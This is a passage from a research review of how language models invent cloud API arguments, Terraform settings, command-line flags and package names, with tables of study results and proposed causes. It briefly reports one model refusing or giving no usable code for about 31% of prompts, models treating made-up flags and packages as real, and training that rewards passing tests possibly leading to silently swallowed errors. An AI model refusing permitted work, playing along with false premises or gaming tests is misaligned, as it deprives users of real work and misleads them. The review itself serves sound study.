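2. For each task, they wrote the start of a program, with its imports, its variables and a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group". The text stops just before the call.
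3. The model writes the call.
4. A dummy function with the same arguments as the real one receives the call. The call is valid if its arguments fit.

The last step checks which arguments the model used but not their values, so a call that passes could still fail on AWS. The table shows results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with task counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Appearances in The Stack v2 | Tasks | No documentation | Documentation every time | Documentation when needed |
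|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 205 | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% |
| 11 to 100 | 150 | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% |
| 0 to 10 | 267 | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% |
| All | 622 | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% |

Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote valid calls to common functions almost every time, but to rare ones in only 103 of 267 tasks. In 87 of the 164 failures on rare functions, it called a function that does not exist, and in 22 it called a real function that did something else. In the other 55, it chose the right function but gave it the wrong arguments. These errors include forgotten arguments as well as invented ones, so GPT-4o invented arguments for the right function in at most 55 of the 267 tasks (21%).

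General programming skill made little difference to how well models handled rare cloud functions. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short standalone functions, GPT-4o scored 90.20% and DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 52.45%. On rare cloud functions, they scored 38.58% and 34.83%.

Supplying documentation helped with rare functions but did a lot of harm with common ones. The model first wrote a call, a search program used that call to find a page of documentation, and the model then tried again with the page in its prompt. Jain and colleagues deliberately made the search find the right page only half the time. The share of GPT-4o's calls to common functions that were valid fell from 93.66% to 54.63%, roughly what one would expect if the model followed whichever page it received.

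The last column of the table shows the results of a simple remedy. The system looked up documentation only if the function in the first attempt did not exist, or if the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 80%. Under this rule, GPT-4o received documentation for about 3% of the common functions and half of the rare ones, and its results improved in every row.

A short list of a function's arguments helped almost as much as its full documentation. Jain and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, and a search that always found the right page. The model wrote valid calls in 41.80% of tasks without help, 52.73% when given only the function's name, and 86.82% when also given a list of the required and optional arguments. The full documentation, which was about thirteen times as long, raised this to 88.75%.

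These results are dated, since GPT-4o is more than two years old and had to write each call from memory, with no chance to run it and read the error. No one appears to have published CloudAPIBench results for 2026 models. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) studies a related problem, libraries that have changed since a model's training. It found that wrong parameters, either unsupported or missing, were the most common update-related failure, at 26.6%. In some tasks, the prompt included documentation for a function newly added to the library. When models failed to use that function at all, they invented a nonexistent one in 63% of cases and left the new function out in the rest. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often the models failed.

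Dasu and colleagues come closer to measuring how often newer models invent things in ordinary use. Besides requests for impossible things, they gave 17 models with downloadable weights 91 ordinary, solvable tasks. Of the 1,547 answers to these tasks, 70 (4.5%) contained something that does not exist or a false claim. The rate was 16% for CodeLlama 7B, from 2023, and zero for Gemma 4 31B, from 2026.

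MiniMax-M3, another 2026 model, has a hallucination rate of 9%, which is probably misleading. It used up its output limit on eight of the 91 tasks, and the researchers generally counted an empty answer as a hallucination. In one clear case of invention, it wrote a Java program that called `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, a method that Java's standard library has never had.

The 4.5% figure covers invented packages, functions and claims as well as options, so the rate for options alone must be lower. That figure also leaves out the leading commercial models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested several of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for invented packages.

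### GPT-4o's Terraform files

The most detailed count of invented settings comes from Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*. They had GPT-4o write a Terraform file for each of 458 descriptions of AWS infrastructure from an existing benchmark, IaC-Eval. The first check, a technical one, ran `terraform init` and `terraform plan` on each file against LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local computer. Files that passed went through a second check, which compared the planned infrastructure with the request.

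Only 170 files (37.1%) passed the technical check, and 124 (27.1%) also passed the second check. The other 46 were valid Terraform but did not define what was requested. In one task, the request was for a serverless cluster, but GPT-4o defined an ordinary one.

The other 288 files produced 774 technical errors.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Argument that the provider does not allow | 326 |
| Required argument missing | 140 |
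| Block that the provider does not support | 104 |
| Required block missing | 64 |
| Resource type that does not exist | 44 |
| Reference to a file that Terraform cannot find | 23 |
| All others | 73 |

Nekrasov and colleagues classified 503 of GPT-4o's errors in Terraform code as factual. Of these, 474 were unsupported arguments, blocks or resource types, which made up 61% of all technical errors. Only 12 errors involved Terraform's grammar.

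The counts do not establish that most of GPT-4o's files contained an invented setting. A single file could contain many errors (the worst had 17), and Nekrasov and colleagues do not report how many files had at least one unsupported argument. They also do not report how many correct arguments GPT-4o wrote, so the error rate per argument cannot be calculated from their figures.

The tasks were difficult to get right. Only 59% of the benchmark's own reference answers passed `terraform plan` before Nekrasov and colleagues repaired it. GPT-4o's 37.1% looks less poor by comparison, although some of the reference answers may have failed only because they were out of date.

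### Outdated or never real?

A rejected argument may have existed in an earlier version of the provider. To separate outdated arguments from invented ones, Nekrasov and colleagues searched entries from 2017 to April 2025 in the provider's changelog, which lists the changes in each version. They counted a rejected argument as outdated if an entry for the resource mentioned its name and described it as deprecated, meaning due for removal. They counted all others as hallucinated.

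| Rejected by Terraform | Outdated | Counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 17 | 309 |
| Blocks | 2 | 102 |
| Resource types | 0 | 44 |

By this count, 455 of the 474 had never existed. The true number is probably lower, because the second column contains whatever the search failed to explain. In one of the paper's examples, Terraform rejected the argument `set_identifier` in a record that directs web traffic, with the message that it did not expect the argument "here". The provider does have `set_identifier`, but as an argument of the record itself, and GPT-4o had probably written it inside one of the record's blocks. The changelog does not describe the argument as deprecated, so the rule would count it as hallucinated. The rule would also count an argument as hallucinated if its changelog entry used the word "removed" instead of "deprecated".

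Few of the errors seem to come from settings that the developers had formally retired. The rest are invented names and real names in the wrong place, in unknown proportions. Terraform rejects both, but a misplaced argument only needs to be moved, while an invented one may stand for something the provider cannot do.

### What documentation changed for Terraform

Nekrasov and colleagues then repeated the test with documentation in the prompt. The simplest method split the provider's documentation into short passages and added the five that best matched the request. A second method used the same search to identify the relevant resources, then looked them up in a database of arguments and blocks. It added a structured list of each resource's required and optional arguments and blocks to the prompt, with an example. Three further versions refined this lookup. The table covers 457 tasks.

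| What the prompt contained | Passed the technical check | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 37.2% | 27.1% |
| Also five passages of documentation | 70.2% | 52.5% |
| Also a structured list of arguments | 80.3% | 58.4% |
| The list, with optional settings chosen to fit the request | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| The same, with descriptions written by a language model | 83.2% | 62.6% |
| The same, with related resources added | 80.3% | 60.4% |

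The paper's abstract gives an overall success rate of 62.6%, which is for the best version the researchers built. Its introduction gives 60.4%, which is for the last version. The abstract also mistakenly gives the technical success rate as 75.3%. In the best version, 83.2% of files passed the technical check, and 75.3% of those passed the second check.

Factually wrong settings fell from 502 to 136 with passages of documentation and to 61 with the structured list. As with CloudAPIBench, a plain list of accepted arguments accounted for much of the improvement. Later refinements added little, and the four versions with structured lists did not differ significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

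Documentation helped less with the second check, which was whether a technically valid file matched the request. Between 72.8% and 75.3% of these files did, whatever the prompt contained. A list of valid arguments can keep a model from inventing one, but it doesn't specify which kind of cluster the user wants.

The gains may be smaller in practice. The researchers collected documentation only for the 199 resource types that the benchmark uses. The AWS provider has more than a thousand, so a search through all of them would more often return the wrong one. The search already missed resources among the 199. Nekrasov and colleagues examined ten failed files from one of the better versions and traced 70% of the factual errors to resources that the search had not found.

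### Newer models and the missing variables

In May 2026, Vargas and colleagues tested seven models on 17 of the same 458 tasks. All 17 involved storage, encryption keys or private networks on AWS. They varied how much security information each prompt contained and whether it included an example file. Each model attempted every combination of task and prompt version five times, producing 510 files. The percentages in the table are shares of all 510.

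| Model | Passed `validate` | Also passed `plan` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 435 (85.3%) | 318 (62.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 410 (80.4%) | 363 (71.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 401 (78.6%) | 303 (59.4%) |
| WizardCoder 33B | 397 (77.8%) | 324 (63.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 249 (48.8%) | 205 (40.2%) |
| CodeLlama 13B | 132 (25.9%) | 124 (24.3%) |
| Magicoder 7B | 108 (21.2%) | 82 (16.1%) |

(The study calls the second model Claude Opus 4, but its settings show that it was Claude Opus 4.5.)

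GPT-5.4's 85.3% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 37.1%, because GPT-4o's files also had to pass `plan`. The fair comparison is with the last column. The tasks differ too. Storage and networks are among the most common things people build on AWS, and models do best on what they have seen often. The results for WizardCoder 33B, an old model, suggest how much this matters. It solved only 8.93% of the full set of tasks in the original IaC-Eval study, which also checked whether the result matched the request. Here it comes within a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro at `validate` and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at `plan`.

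That last result has an odd explanation. Across the seven models, 413 files passed `validate` and then failed `plan`, and 346 of them failed because a variable had no value. The files contained something like this:

```
variable "bucket_name" {
  type = string
}
```

The variable has no default, so Terraform needs a value from outside the file. The user can supply one with a flag, an environment variable or a separate file, or type it at Terraform's prompt. The automatic test supplied no value, so `plan` stopped.

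Most Terraform users would not call a variable without a default a defect. AWS does not allow two buckets with the same name, so a default name would fail for the second person who used the file. Passwords should not have defaults either. The model has also declared the variable, and the error message names it, so the user knows what to supply. This makes it much less troublesome than an undeclared environment variable that the user has to find in a program's code.

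It does become a defect if the request already contained the value or the user asked for a file that works without edits. Vargas and colleagues do not report how many of the 346 were of this kind.

The example file shown to the models seems to have caused many of these failures. It used variables without defaults, which is normal in Terraform, and models that saw it tended to do the same, which lowered their scores. Of GPT-5.4's 255 files, 185 passed both stages without the example and 133 passed with it. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 200 to 163 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 177 to 126.

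Of GPT-5.4's 117 failures at `plan`, 29 had causes other than missing variable values, mostly functions that it had used incorrectly. If supplying the missing values would have fixed the other 88, 406 of its 510 files (79.6%) would have passed both stages.

Invented options would normally show up earlier, at `validate`, where GPT-5.4 failed 75 times and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 100 times. Vargas and colleagues describe these failures but do not count them by type. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly referred to resources that their own files did not define, such as an encryption key. A file with this defect can fail even if every argument in it is real. Gemini 2.5 Pro, WizardCoder 33B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B more often used syntax that the current provider does not accept, including the `versioning_configuration` block.

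Some of these failures also depended on which version of the provider Terraform downloaded. The researchers did not fix the version, and the files ran mostly with 6.44.0 but sometimes with 5.100.0 or older. An argument can be valid in one version and unknown in another.

There is still no count of invented Terraform arguments for any model newer than GPT-4o. The descriptions suggest that invented arguments are no longer the main problem for the better models on common resources. Rare resources may differ, as they did in CloudAPIBench. Neither Terraform study tested a coding agent that could run `terraform validate` and correct the file.

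### Command-line flags

There is even less evidence on command-line flags. No study published by early December 2026 seems to report how often models invent flags in ordinary work. The available test sets are either artificial or count flags together with other errors.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that checks shell commands before they run, but created the invalid flags by altering valid commands. The study also includes 42 commands that a Claude model actually wrote, all of them valid. This is limited evidence that such errors are rare, because if 7% of the model's commands contained an error, a sample of 42 would still have about a one in twenty chance of containing none.

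Dasu and colleagues' requests for nonexistent things included made-up compiler flags. One prompt asked for help with `-Zsecure-runtime`, a flag that the Rust compiler does not have, and 16 of the 17 models gave answers that treated it as real. The answer from OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B described the flag as experimental and available only in the "nightly" version of the compiler, then added installation commands and a table of common problems and solutions. Trying the flag with the standard compiler would seem to confirm this explanation, because that version responds to every flag starting with `-Z` with a message that the nightly version is required. Only the nightly compiler would report that the flag is unknown.

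Here the user invented the flag and the model accepted it, so 16 out of 17 doesn't measure how often models invent flags unprompted. It suggests what may happen when someone misremembers a flag or copies it from a faulty manual. The wording of such a request also matters. Across all 270 impossible requests in the study, models complied 64% of the time when the task was to write an example for internal documentation, and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language.

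Other studies of shell commands use broader categories. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) lists three ways models fail: extra text around the command, the wrong program and invalid syntax. Invented flags are not on the list, perhaps because they were rare or because the researchers did not look for them separately. *ReTerm* (2026), a study of terminal agents, groups nonexistent commands and unsuitable arguments into one category of misused commands.

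*ReTerm* found that its trained agent recovered from misused commands more often than from any other kind of error. For the other four kinds, such as poor planning or inadequate testing, it recovered at most 32% of the time. An agent that types an invented flag normally sees the error message at once and can look up the right one. It gets no error message about a flag that it writes into an installation guide or backup script and never runs, so that flag is more likely to reach the user.

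## Do AI-written projects name the packages they need?

Models invent whole packages as well as options. Programmers usually install packages from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A program known as a package manager installs whatever the project's dependency manifest lists. A manifest can be wrong in three ways, and this imaginary program for stamping dates on photos has all three faults:

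```python
# stamp.py
import cv2
import yaml
import example_stamp
```

```
# requirements.txt
opencv-python==4.8.0
example-stamp
```

- No package named `example-stamp` exists (the name stands in for one that a model has invented). Python's package manager, pip, reports that it cannot find the package and stops.
- `opencv-python` is real, but its version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74. There is no release 4.8.0, so pip would stop here too.
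- The manifest omits PyYAML, the package that provides `yaml`. If this were the only fault, the installation would succeed and the program would stop at `import yaml`. On a computer that already had PyYAML the program would work, so its author might never notice.

A package version can also exist but be incompatible with the code or with other packages. In an example from *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), code written for version 4.36.2 of a library may call `model.push_to_hub()`, which is missing or works differently in older versions such as 4.8.0. Two packages can also need different versions of a third, so pip cannot install them together.

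### Packages that exist nowhere

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote this line in a JavaScript program that sends performance data to a monitoring service:

```javascript
const { NodeSDK } = require('@opentelemetry/auto');
```

`NodeSDK` is real, but it comes from `@opentelemetry/sdk-node`. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, npm has 170 packages whose names start with `@opentelemetry/`, but `@opentelemetry/auto` is not one of them.

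Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large count of such names in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

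An import statement does not reliably identify a package, as `cv2` and `yaml` show. The researchers therefore collected package names in three other ways:

1. They searched the answers for install commands such as `pip install`, which appeared in 7% of them.
2. They gave each piece of code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it needed.
3. They gave the model the original task again and asked which packages the task would need.

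They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024 and counted any name not on the lists as invented.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, including 205,474 different names. The overall rate mostly reflects the 13 of 16 models with downloadable weights, which invented 21.7% of their packages. The other three, all OpenAI GPT models, averaged 5.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Since most of the names came from the researchers' follow-up questions, 19.7% is not the share of programs that would have failed to install.

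Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A recurring name is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under it, which people may then install when a model suggests that name.

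The researchers tried three remedies on two small models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. Adding suggestions of real packages to the prompt lowered DeepSeek's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24% and CodeLlama's from 26.28% to 13.40%. Asking the models to check their own lists helped DeepSeek a little and CodeLlama hardly at all. Further training on valid answers lowered the rates most, to 2.66% and 10.27%, but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short functions, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

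### Newer models, same prompts

In April 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* gave five newer models the same prompts. Its final version, from November 2026, checks every suspicious name against the live registries. A name counts as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
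|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of invented packages, but it also most often refused or gave no usable code. It did so for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

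These rates are close to those of OpenAI's models in the 2024 study, but the two sets are only roughly comparable because the newer study took names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists. Imports also caused errors in an earlier version of the newer study, which gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a rate of 4.62%. Nearly two thirds of the mentions that the final version removed were correct imports of real packages whose names differ from their import names.

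All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these differ by one character from the name of a real package. About 1% of all the invented names had become real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the commercial models. It is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study, so size may explain much of the improvement. Small open models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them to recommend packages in four programming languages. Each model invented between 16.1% and 47.9% of the names it gave.

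Adding registry information to the prompt lowered the average rate from 22.2% to 11.5% in Python and by more than 20 percentage points in Ruby and Rust. But in JavaScript it raised the average from 23.4% to 36.1%, and seven of the eight models got worse. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm search. Looking things up can make results worse if the search returns the wrong material, as with the cloud functions in CloudAPIBench.

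They also found that some earlier counts wrongly treated Python's built-in modules as invented packages. These modules, such as `math`, need no installation and are not on PyPI. Counting them as invented raised the Python rate by up to 9.4 points in their tests. It is unclear whether this error affects the 19.7% from 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* originally used the package lists from that study, and none of its suspected inventions turned out to be a built-in module.

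Models invent package names far more often when the prompt contains a false one. When Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models for help with a nonexistent npm package, 16 treated it as real, as with the made-up compiler flag. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that they invented packages at rates of 0–10% on routine tasks and 40–73% on prompts designed as bait.

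### Versions that do not fit

The `opencv-python==4.8.0` in the example is a real mistake that appears 46 times in the answers of three models tested in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. One prompt asked for a `requirements.txt` with versions, and the other asked for the version in a comment beside each import.

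GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95.18% of library uses in the comments but only 6.45% in the manifest, where it mostly wrote bare package names. Given a bare name, pip normally installs the latest compatible release. This often works at first, but a year later the same manifest may install a different release and break the program.

When models did give versions, many were wrong. In the comments, 11.23% of library uses had a version or package name that matched no release on PyPI. The researchers counted uses with no version as valid because they assumed the latest release. Among the versions that models specified, the invalid share ranged from 8.7% for GPT-5.4 to 20.6% for Qwen3-30B.

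Wang and colleagues then tried to install each task's packages together under Python 3.12. With the versions from the comments, installation failed for 124 of GPT-5.4's 1,000 tasks, 241 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 472 of Qwen3-235B's. The most common cause was a conflict between packages that needed different versions of the same dependency. Other installations failed because older packages relied on `distutils`, a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes.

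Gemini 3.1 Pro usually gave package versions in comments but rarely in manifests. Installation failed for 343 tasks with its comments and 118 with its manifests. Specifying versions makes a project easier to reproduce only if the versions are correct.

### How many projects run as delivered?

Tests of whole projects can also reveal packages that the manifest omits. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, to Codex and to Gemini with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each agent to list every dependency and its version. They then ran each program on a freshly reset Ubuntu server after installing only the packages listed in its manifest.

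Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without any changes. The rate was 89.2% in Python, 61.9% in JavaScript and 44.0% in Java. The other 95 projects (31.7%) counted as failures, although 14 of them ran and only needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. If those 14 were not counted as failures, the failure rate would be 27.0%.

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, affecting one in thirty projects. One Python project used `bcrypt`, a package for protecting passwords, without listing it. Faults in the code itself, such as wrong file paths, caused 50 failures, and another 16 projects were too malformed to test. Four projects failed because of conflicts with the system. The remaining 15 failures are a mixed group that includes an unknown number of version conflicts.

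The paper gives two figures for the share of projects that omitted a package, 13% and 4.3%. Its breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13 projects, which is 4.3% of 300, so the 13% is probably a count mistakenly written as a percentage.

Vangala and colleagues also report that the projects used 13.5 times as many packages as they declared. The package manager adds indirect dependencies automatically, so this ratio does not measure how many packages the projects should have declared but didn't.

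Two of the same researchers ran a larger test for *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, published in October 2026. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each wrote 50 programs in each of four languages, for 600 projects in total. Claude Code then repeated all its tasks twice, producing another 400 projects. The programs included a file encryption tool, a spell checker and a QR code generator, and none needed an outside service.

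The researchers tested each project in a new Docker container, an isolated system that they deleted afterwards. Each container had Ubuntu 22.04, the basic tools for one language and little else. If a project failed, they gave the agent the error message and let it try again, up to ten times. The table shows how many of the 600 projects ran on the first attempt.

| Language | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini Code Assist |
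|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86% | 88% | 32% |
| JavaScript | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| Java | 18% | 44–88% | about 50% |
| C++ | 36% | 44% | 80% |

(The paper's text gives only a range that covers Codex's Java result. Gemini's Java result follows from the share of failures that it later repaired.)

By the paper's own figures, 134 of 150 JavaScript projects succeeded at the first attempt, against 103 for Python, although the paper describes Python as the language with the highest first-attempt success. After repairs, at least 94% of projects ran in every combination of agent and language, and all of Claude Code's projects ran. Most repairs took one to three rounds.

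The clearest cause of failure was missing operating-system libraries, which C++ programs often rely on. Claude Code wrote C++ projects as if libraries such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption, were already installed. This caused 28 of its 32 first-attempt failures, compared with 5 of Codex's 28 and none of Gemini's 10. The agents fixed all 33 once they had the error message. There is no similar breakdown of causes for the other three languages.

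The researchers also recorded which packages each working program loaded. In JavaScript, the original manifest did not list about 62% of them. Many of these "hidden" packages were indirect dependencies, which npm installs even when the manifest doesn't list them. In Python, the most common hidden package was `six`, a helper that other packages install as a dependency.

Manifests could also list more packages than a task needed. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with a language's built-in modules, Claude Code still added outside packages 91.8% of the time. It never listed the same packages in all three runs of a task, so a team has to check the packages again if the agent rewrites the project. In Python, Java and C++, projects with longer manifests were also more likely to fail on the first attempt, though this may be because harder tasks tend to have longer manifests.

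### What each study counts as a failure

These rates measure different things and do not form a single trend.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Package name missing from the registry lists | Names given by 16 models | 19.7% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Name that no package had at the time | Package mentions, by model | 3.6–5.0% |
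| Djire and colleagues | Name that is neither in the registry nor built in | Names given by small models, by model | 16.1–47.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Version or name that matches no release | Library uses, with versions in comments | 11.2% |
| Vangala and colleagues | Project that does not fully work as delivered, for any reason | Projects | 31.7% |
| *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* | Project that does not run at the first attempt | Projects, by agent and language | 4–82% |

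A project that lists ten real packages and one invented package has an error rate of 9% if researchers count package names, but 100% if they count projects. A project with a perfect manifest and a bug in its code counts as a failure only in the last two rows.

Studies also define "hallucinated" differently. Half of the names that Raj and Sahu flagged belong to real packages that resemble better-known ones, such as `pil`. For the programming language Go, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if its web address cannot be reached. The patchwork study put unlisted and nonexistent packages in the same category.

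The two project studies also can't show whether agents have improved, because their tasks and prompts differed. Claude Code's success rate in Java fell from 80% in the first study to 18% in the second, and Gemini's in Python fell from 100% to 32%, but the agents are unlikely to have become that much worse. The second prompt also asked for exact versions of indirect dependencies, which gave the agents many more version numbers to get wrong.

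## Why do models make these errors?

A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one by how likely it is to come next. It estimates this from the text in front of it, including the request and any files it has read, and from patterns it learned in training. If neither contains the name of a setting, the model can only guess, and the name it produces may look just like a real one.

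Researchers have proposed more specific causes. Some are supported by experiments that change one factor and measure the effect. Others are explanations that researchers gave after finding the errors, which is weaker evidence because several causes can produce the same error.

| Proposed cause | What it could produce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from naming conventions | An argument that sounds right but does not exist | Experiments |
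| Rarely seen tools | Wrong arguments for an obscure cloud function | Experiments |
| Outdated training data | An option that the library has dropped | Mostly inferred |
| Training examples with conflicting conventions | Seconds in one file, milliseconds in another | Inferred |
| A view of only part of the project | A variable that no file declares | Experiments |
| Separate sessions | Three names for one time limit | Mostly inferred, with small experiments |
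| Outdated instruction files | New code that uses an abandoned convention | Experiments |
| Unclear requirements | A default that the user did not want | Mostly inferred |
| Training that rewards passing tests | Errors that the program silently swallows | Indirect |

### Working backwards from the errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, made the most detailed attempt to infer causes from faulty code. They used 230 Python tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark built from real repositories. Each task requires one function and includes a description, a correct version and tests.

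The six models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, CodeGen 350M, PanGu-α 2.6B, DeepSeekCoder 6.7B, CodeLlama 7B and StarCoder2 7B. All date from 2024 or earlier, and five of them are very small by current standards. Each model wrote ten answers per task, or 13,800 in total, which the researchers sorted in three steps:

1. They ran the tests on the 1,380 answers to 23 of the tasks. Two people compared the failed answers with the correct code and found 17 kinds of problem.
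2. The researchers grouped these into eight types and three broad categories.
3. Three experienced Python programmers labelled the answers to the remaining tasks. They found two more kinds of problem, both of which fitted the existing types.

| Category | Type of problem | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the request (43.53%) | Missing or wrong behaviour | 36.66% |
| | Poor security, speed or style | 6.86% |
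| Conflict with general knowledge (31.91%) | Misuse of a library function | 20.41% |
| | Ignorance of a subject, such as a file format | 8.82% |
| | Misuse of a whole library | 2.68% |
| Conflict with the project (24.56%) | Wrong data, configuration, files or connections | 12.36% |
| | Undefined or unimported names | 11.26% |
| | Unsuitable environment, such as an old Python version | 0.94% |

The percentages are shares of all the problems found, so they don't show how often the models failed. They also don't give separate figures for invented parameters, which are counted with missing checks and mishandled errors in the 20.41%, or for undefined configuration fields, which are counted with wrong file paths and network addresses in the 12.36%.

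Zhang and colleagues infer four causes from examples: flawed training data, poor understanding of the request, missing knowledge and a lack of information about the rest of the repository. In one example, a model wrote code that read a settings file with `yaml.load()`, which can run harmful code hidden in the file. The researchers point to 256,000 lines of public Python code that use this function instead of the safer `yaml.safe_load()`. The model may well have learned this from those lines, but confirming it would require training a similar model without them.

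The proposed remedy, retrieval, is closer to an experiment. A program cut each repository into overlapping passages of 20 lines, leaving out the correct answer. It then compared the words in each passage with the words in the task and put the ten closest matches into the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate rose from 10.40% to 14.78%. The other models improved too, but none exceeded 5.22%.

With retrieval, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 34 of the 230 tasks, up from about 24, but it failed about seven (30%) of the tasks it had originally solved. It must therefore have solved about 17 new ones. Retrieval helped least with general knowledge, as one would expect, since the passages came from the project and not from library manuals.

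### Plausible names and unfamiliar tools

Many invented names are ones a programmer might have guessed. CodeGen wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` to represent a year, but the function accepts arguments such as `days` and `weeks` and has none for years. PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema()` in a project with a function named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. In an example from *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B correctly worked out when a web request had failed but tried to get the details with `getErrorCode()`, which the project does not define.

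Mohammadi and colleagues directly tested how familiar names affect the code models write. They asked models from seven families to update code that uses Pydantic, a Python library for checking data and settings, without opening any files. In 32 of 36 attempts, the code passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed the library's functions and options without changing what they did, the code passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 attempts. The failed tests depended on the new names for validators, settings and configuration rules.

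In a further 52 trials, the prompt included the new names, and the number of renamed items varied. The models used the right name for 30% of the renamed items when there were five, and for 18% when there were ten or nineteen. More often, they used the old name or both names. Mixed use rose from 8% with five renamed items to 39% with nineteen. So a familiar name can make code inconsistent even when the correct name is in the prompt.

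A model that has never seen a tool has no familiar name to fall back on. Mohammadi and colleagues invented four libraries and set 12 requirements for updating code that used each one. Without the library's rules, none of the 154 attempts met any of the requirements. With the rules and the source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. The first result is unsurprising because nobody could know the rules of an invented library. It is the extreme case of a pattern seen on CloudAPIBench, where GPT-4o's calls became less reliable as functions became rarer.

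Guessing again rarely helps if the right value isn't obvious. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave agents real online services to query, and 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. In 11 of those, the agent had tried another value, such as `cybersecurity` in place of `information security`, but none of the retries found anything.

The model was free to choose a new name for the web service's time limit, and `--timeout`, `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` or `TIMEOUT_SECONDS` would each have worked if every file had used it. Neither guessing nor rarity therefore fully explains why the model used all three.

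### Old data and mixed conventions

A model's knowledge ends when its training does, so it may write code that used to be correct but no longer is. For example, since PyYAML 6, released in 2021, calling `yaml.load()` with only the text of the file raises an error.

But outdated knowledge explains only some of the errors. Of the 474 Terraform settings that GPT-4o got wrong, the search of the provider's changelog could link only 19 to outdated knowledge. Outdated knowledge also can't explain names that have never appeared in any manual.

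Conflicting conventions in the training data could explain why files disagree. Public code uses many names for a time limit, and gives it sometimes in seconds and sometimes in milliseconds. A model trained on this code learns several reasonable answers and may give a different one each time. This is a plausible explanation for the three names, but there is little evidence for it. A proper test would be to train one model on code with uniform conventions and another on code with mixed ones, then compare the projects they write.

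Another experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues gives indirect support. Agents added code to projects whose existing code consistently followed good practices, such as storing money as whole cents. The agents followed those practices in only 33% of their decisions when the project had no written standard, but every time when a written standard also required them. The existing code alone was evidently not enough to override the agents' defaults, which presumably came from training.

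### A view of only part of the project

A model can't copy a name from a file it hasn't read. Mohammadi and colleagues measured this effect using tasks with eight groups of three files. The files in each group had to share an arbitrary value, which four tests depended on. The researchers then removed some of the values. The median attempt passed all 32 tests with no values missing, 24 with two missing, 16 with four and none with all eight. Each missing value caused only its own four tests to fail.

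Placing a value 128,000 characters from the edit instead of right beside it made no measurable difference. For prompts of that length, the result depended on whether the prompt included the value at all.

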